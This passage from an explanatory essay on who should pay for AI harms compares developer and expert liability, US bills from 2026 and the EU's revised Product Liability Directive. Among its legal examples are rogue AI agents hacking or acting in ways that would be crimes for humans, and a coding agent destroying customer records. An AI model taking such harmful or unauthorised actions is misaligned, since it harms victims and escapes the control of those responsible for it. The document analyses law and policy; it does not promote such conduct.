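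If the expert is liable ("operator liability"), the expert checks the model's answers whenever that is worthwhile and takes only sensible risks. But the developer spends nothing on reliability, because it does not pay for the harm and cannot charge more for an improvement that buyers cannot see. If the developer is liable instead, it invests in reliability, though less than would be ideal. The expert then has less reason to check, because the developer will pay for any harm from following the model's advice.

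Operator liability can therefore be the better rule only if it leads experts to check answers when checking is worth the cost. De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with made-up figures. The expert gains 4 from the risky option, which has a 30% chance of causing a harm of 20 and a loss of reputation worth 4. Checking an answer costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. These figures imply the following net benefits to society:

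| Reliable answers before the developer invests | Expert liable | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| 65% | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 80% | 2.04 | 2.19 |
| 90% | 2.36 | 2.60 |

With a 50% reliable model, a liable developer would raise reliability to about 63%, but this is worth less than the checking a liable expert would have done. The two rules do equally well with a model that is about 65% reliable, which gives the correct answer about 83% of the time because hallucinations are sometimes right by luck. With an 80% reliable model, a liable expert would still check, but the developer's investment is worth more. At 90%, the expert would not check under either rule, so only developer liability helps.

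The cheapest cost avoider can therefore change as the technology improves, and a legislature that names one party in advance may have to revisit its choice. Better checking by experts can also give a developer less reason to prevent mistakes, because it expects the experts to catch them, much as in the "tragedy of common safety".

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which the developer pays only if the expert checked the answer. This often removes the need for operator liability, but courts would have to verify that the expert checked and sometimes what the expert found. Some experts would also check answers only to escape liability. Splitting the loss gives each party part of the right incentive, but increasing one party's share always weakens the other's incentive.

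Most of this conflict disappears if buyers can see how reliable the model is. They will then pay more for a more reliable one, and operator liability produces both the right investment and the right amount of checking. This is Coase's argument again, and it suggests that good independent testing of AI models would strengthen the case for making deployers and users liable.

The model assumes a single developer who can always pay in full, and no contracts that shift the loss. It also assumes that experts judge risks correctly. If they trust the AI too much, they will check too little even when they are liable, which weakens the case for operator liability. The tie at 65% comes from invented figures, so a court can't use it to decide whether a particular AI system has passed the threshold for a task such as reading X-rays.

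### Harms too large to pay for

An AI catastrophe could cost far more than the company responsible is worth, and liability gives a company no reason to prevent losses it could never pay for.

In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) model a company that decides how much autonomy to give its product and how much to spend on safety research. They find that making the company pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can leave society better off, because it discourages excessive autonomy, even if the company does less research as a result.

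This approach cannot be fully efficient when the research targets only the extreme risk. This is probably because such research does not reduce what the company pays for ordinary accidents, so raising those payments does not encourage it. Chen and Hua conclude that regulation to limit the extreme risk can work better than liability in this case.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that would make the developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for all catastrophic harm that their models cause. The bill would exempt deployers and users. The developers are probably the cheapest avoiders of such harm, but liability alone would not make them take full account of it.

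### Washington in late 2026

The Trump administration has presented lawsuits under existing law as an alternative to new safety rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate", as *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, takes a similar view. On 9 October, the president's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Bessent's argument is about prevention, but it places liability on the developer without comparing the developer with anyone else.

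Existing law may not do what Bessent wants. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence while the industry is still working out what reasonable care involves. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to provide when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston warned in Stanciuc's report that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that nobody might be liable.

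A "light-touch" federal framework that The Fulcrum summarized in 2026 holds that developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. Under that rule, the developer in the hospital example would not be liable, even if it could easily have refused the request.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. It would make developers liable for harm caused by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan presents the draft as a way to hold developers accountable. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as making it easier for third parties to sue. These arguments rest on accountability and compensation, not on the cost of prevention. The rule would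 suit the coding agent when each loss is $50,000, but at $500,000 something else would have to get the deployers to keep backups.

A week earlier, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had proposed making both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, a standard closer to negligence than to strict liability. The senators argued that liability would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Their argument is closer to Calabresi's reasoning than Trahan's is, though it still doesn't compare what prevention would cost each side.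 The criminal penalties probably fit the exception that Calabresi and Hirschoff made for conduct that is clearly not worth its cost.

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, divides liability in a way Calabresi might have recognized. It would treat AI systems as products and generally hold the developer liable. A deployer would become liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, in which case it often knows more about the danger than the developer. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, liability would give developers an incentive to design safely. In a statement from Hawley's office, Durbin also stressed that victims should be able to sue. Two more senators had cosponsored the bill by March 2026, when Senator Marsha Blackburn released a broader draft that would impose a duty of care on both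 developers and deployers.

A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would let victims collect the full amount from any liable developer, distributor or deployer, and would then divide the loss according to how much each party contributed to the harm. The party that contributed most will often, but not always, be the one that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The bill would also void contracts in which a leading developer shifts its liability to other businesses. This would protect small companies that have to accept whatever terms they are offered, but it could also block a sensible contract in which a deployer takes on the risk because it can keep backups more cheaply. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

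## How the European Union has assigned liability for AI

The European Union's revised product liability law covers AI along with other software and applies from 9 December 2026. There is no separate EU liability law for AI. The revised law followed an expert report, a parliamentary resolution and a proposed directive that the European Commission later withdrew. The experts discussed the cheapest cost avoider by name, but European proposals have more often placed liability on whoever controls the risk or aimed to help victims prove their case.

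In European legal usage, a "producer", "manufacturer" or "provider" is usually the developer. An "operator" is usually the deployer, but can also be a private user, such as the owner of a self-driving car, or a developer that keeps running its system after selling it.

### Liability follows control

In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies worried that existing law might put losses on the wrong people. The right person might be whoever behaved badly, benefited from the activity, controlled the risk, or was the cheapest cost avoider or cheapest buyer of insurance. The experts did not expect these criteria to conflict much. They thought the cheapest cost avoider was usually whoever could simply stop behaving badly or whoever controlled the risk.

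That is often true, but exercising control can be expensive. The users of the coding agent in the previous section could stop any command before it ran, but checking the commands cost more than it saved.

The experts' main example was the self-driving car. The owner of an ordinary car decides when, where and how to drive it, and is therefore the cheapest cost avoider. The owner of a self-driving car chooses only when and where to go, while the producer's software chooses the route and speed. One argument in the group was that this made the producer the cheapest cost avoider. The counterargument was that the owner still decides to use the car and benefits from it, and that a liable producer would pass the cost of insurance on to owners anyway. This last point is weak, because a liable producer can save money by making its cars safer even if buyers end up paying for the insurance.

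The group settled on strict liability for the operator, meaning the person who controls the risk of the operation and benefits from it. If there are two operators, the one with more control should pay. The "frontend operator" decides how to use the technology, like the owner of a car. The "backend operator" continuously defines the technology's features and supports it, like the company that updates the car's software. The experts thought that the frontend operator would very often have more control, but that for highly automated cars a legislature could designate the company running the system as the liable operator.

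They wanted this rule only for technology that can seriously injure people in public places, such as vehicles, drones and heavy delivery robots. They reasoned that people hurt by similar dangers should have similar claims to compensation. Other operators would be liable for fault, which broadly means negligence, if they chose an unsuitable system or failed to monitor and maintain it. A hospital would also be liable for a surgical robot as it is for a human surgeon. Once robots outperform surgeons, the robot would be judged against other robots that the hospital could reasonably have used.

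Producers would be strictly liable for defects, including those that appeared after the sale while the producers still controlled updates. They would also have to build in logging where it was useful and not too expensive. Suppose two self-driving cars collide and the owner of one refuses to hand over its log. The court would presume that the log supported the victim's case. If the car had never kept a log, its owner might have to pay the victim but could recover the money from the producer. This puts the cost of the missing evidence on the party that could most easily have recorded it.

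In October 2020 the European Parliament (2020) voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to adopt *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, a resolution asking the Commission to propose a regulation on operators' liability. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable for harm to life, health and property, as the law firm CMS explains in *Regulating high-risk AI*. Other operators would be liable only if they were at fault. If several operators were involved, they would share the loss according to how much control each had. Parliament did not list the systems that counted as high-risk.

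### One avoider or several

In *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, Li, Faure and Havu (2022) apply the economics of accident law to both texts. They object that the experts and Parliament were looking for a single cheapest cost avoider among parties who control different risks. For example, the owner of a self-driving car cannot correct faulty map data, and the map company cannot make the owner maintain the brakes. The objection applies more to the experts than to Parliament, which would have divided the loss. But under Parliament's rule, a party with 20% of the control would pay 20% of the loss, even if only that party could have prevented the accident.

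Li and colleagues would choose a liability rule for each party separately. They would hold developers strictly liable because developers know the design best, can reduce its risks at the lowest cost, can usually afford to pay, and can spread losses through their prices. They would also impose strict liability on companies that provide essential continuing services, such as map data, even when the system is not especially dangerous. Li and colleagues find Parliament inconsistent because it proposed fault liability for the backend operators of ordinary systems but elsewhere treated backend operators as producers.

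Deployers and users should normally be liable only for negligence. Strict liability makes sense for them if the activity is extremely dangerous and they have substantial control over it. As systems become more autonomous, deployers and users make fewer decisions, so making them liable prevents fewer accidents, although they still have to maintain and update the systems.

This combination works well for the coding agent. When each loss is $50,000, adding backups to the developer's fix would cost $2 million and save only $0.9 million, so a court should not require them. The developer makes the fix, and the total cost is $2 million. When each loss is $500,000, the backups would save $9 million, so deployers who omit them are negligent. Both parties then take precautions, and the total cost is $4 million. These are the lowest possible totals, and making only one party liable would not achieve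 both. However, a court has to set the right standard of care for deployers, which requires the kind of calculation the 1972 test was meant to avoid.

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study commissioned by a European Parliament committee, instead recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator. Victims would know whom to sue, but other parties would take fewer precautions. The rule would also prevent the problem of each party relying on the other to take care. The choice probably depends on whether the operator can use contracts to get the other parties to take precautions.

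### Help with proof

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive under which developers and deployers would each remain liable for their own fault under national law. The directive did not choose between them, but it would make fault easier for victims to prove. A court could order the developer or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. If the defendant refused, the court would presume a breach of the relevant duty of care.

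The proposal also made causation easier to prove. If a clinic skipped legally required monitoring of its diagnostic system and the system then missed a tumour, the patient would have to prove the clinic's fault and show that the missed diagnosis caused harm. But if the skipped monitoring had probably influenced the system's answer, the court could presume that it caused the missed diagnosis, and the clinic would have to disprove this. The presumption was narrower for systems that were not high-risk.

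These rules were meant to make claims easier to prove, but they also affect prevention. Suppose a $60 precaution would prevent $100 of expected harm. A company that expects victims to win only 40% of their cases faces $40 of expected liability if it omits the precaution, so it saves $20 by doing so. If it expects victims to win 70% of their cases, its expected liability rises to $70 and it takes the precaution.

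The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

A second proposal from 2022 did become law as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a product liability law from 1985. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

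The directive uses the term "manufacturer", and its recitals, which give the reasons for the rules, state that this includes providers of AI systems. For AI, the main roles work out like this:

| Role | Liable for a defective AI product? |
|---|---|
| Developer that sells its own system | Yes, as the manufacturer |
| Company that builds another developer's model into its product | Yes, as the manufacturer of the whole product |
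| Developer of that model | Yes, if the model made the product defective |
| Deployer that sells the system under its own name | Yes, as a manufacturer |
| Deployer that substantially modifies a system and puts it into service | Yes, unless the defect is in a part it did not affect |
| Deployer that uses a system unchanged | No, but national negligence law may apply |
| Importer of a system from outside the EU | Yes, alongside the developer |
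| Distributor | Only if no liable company in the EU can be identified and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month |
| Private user | No |

Developers face product liability and most deployers face negligence, which is close to what Li and colleagues recommended. Essential digital services, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, count as components if the manufacturer has authorised them, so their providers can be liable too. But Li and colleagues warned that product liability is weaker than true strict liability because the victim must show a defect, so the developer pays nothing if an accident happens without one.

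Lawmakers mostly justified the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) as a fair division of risk and a way to protect consumers, which differs from Calabresi's aim. For example, an importer of an American model may know little about how it works, but it can be held liable because, according to the recitals, victims need someone in Europe against whom they can enforce a claim.

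If several companies are liable, the victim can collect full compensation from any one of them, and that company can then seek repayment from the others under national law. Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted something similar for injured bystanders, but with the cheapest cost avoider ultimately bearing the loss. The directive does not require that outcome, and it even lets the manufacturer of the finished product agree not to seek repayment from a small software company.

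Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use for work. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, privacy violations or discrimination. If the coding agent destroyed a firm's customer records, the directive would therefore give the firm no claim against the developer, even if the developer was the cheapest cost avoider. Lawmakers excluded professional data to avoid too many lawsuits, which in Calabresi's terms is an attempt to reduce tertiary costs.

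#### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and its interaction with other products. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer also can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Calabresi and Hirschoff had similar doubts about warnings.

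Under this test, courts don't directly consider whether a safer design would have been worth its cost, as they do under the main American test for design defects. That matters for AI because its faults tend to be in the design, and because the public may misjudge how safe it is. If drivers wrongly believe that a driver-assistance system needs no supervision, a court that adopted their expectations could make the developer pay for accidents that drivers could have prevented more cheaply by watching the road. If the public expects AI to make mistakes, the developer might escape liability even when a fix would have been cheap.

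Courts must assess expectations objectively, which should limit both errors. They must also consider official safety requirements, and regulators can compare costs and benefits when they write them. But it would be simpler to ask which party could have prevented a particular kind of fault more cheaply. A developer is usually better placed to find errors in training data, and a user to notice that a warning light is on.

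Liability for malicious use is harder to assign. A developer's liability is not reduced when a third party, such as a hacker, exploits a defect. But if an anonymous user asks a model for software to attack a hospital, as in the previous section's example, the victim would first have to show that the model was defective. That may be difficult because the recitals describe foreseeable use partly in terms of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A developer that could easily have refused the request might therefore still avoid liability.

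#### Proof and defences

Victims must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court will presume the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Someone injured by an AI system does not have to explain how it works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

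The recitals justify this help on the ground that manufacturers know far more about their products than victims do. Knowledge was also half of the 1972 test for who should pay, but here it determines who has to produce evidence. Disclosure may not solve the problem Ramakrishnan identified, where a company avoids studying a danger so that it won't create evidence against itself. A court can make the company compile information it already has, but can't make it hand over the results of a study it never did.

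A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It cannot do so if the defect came from software, updates or a lack of safety updates within its control. If the victim negligently fails to install a security update that the manufacturer supplied, a court can reduce or refuse compensation. These rules give manufacturers a reason to supply updates and users a reason to install them.

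The most disputed defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The expert group wanted to remove it where it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur. Li and colleagues argue that liability for undiscoverable dangers prevents few accidents and discourages useful products, so a separate scheme should compensate people harmed by them. One possible reply, based on Calabresi's example of a dangerous medicine, is that liability can also encourage research that makes later products safer.

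The directive keeps the defence but bases it on the best knowledge available, not on what the company knew. A developer that skips a standard test cannot use the defence for a defect the test would have found, but developers have less reason to invent new tests. Member states can remove the defence for certain products if they can justify doing so in the public interest, and some can keep older exceptions.

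The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date, 9 December, would have left products released that day under neither the old law nor the new one, and the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected it.

### The dispute in Parliament

In October 2026, the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to propose AI liability rules again. Stanciuc reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese member of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal of the earlier proposal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to try again. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer would have to pay, and wanted a new act that also covered the testing and development of AI.

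The charger example supports the revised product liability directive, which Parliament had already passed, better than it supports the proposal the Commission withdrew. Under the revised directive, the manufacturer of a defective AI product that injures someone already has to pay without proof of fault. The withdrawn proposal would have helped more with harms outside that directive, such as discrimination, and with claims against deployers, but victims would still have had to prove fault or rely on a presumption of it. Rules on testing and development would fit Calabresi's concern with prevention better, because they would apply to the developer before anyone was hurt.

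Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act and needed less regulation. The act's rules on how companies develop and use AI can prevent harm without a lawsuit, but they don't compensate victims, and parts of the act were not yet in force. Kokalari had led Parliament's work on the package that weakened the act and delayed a core part of it. These changes could also affect liability, because a victim can use the breach of a mandatory safety rule to establish a presumption of defect only if the rule applies.
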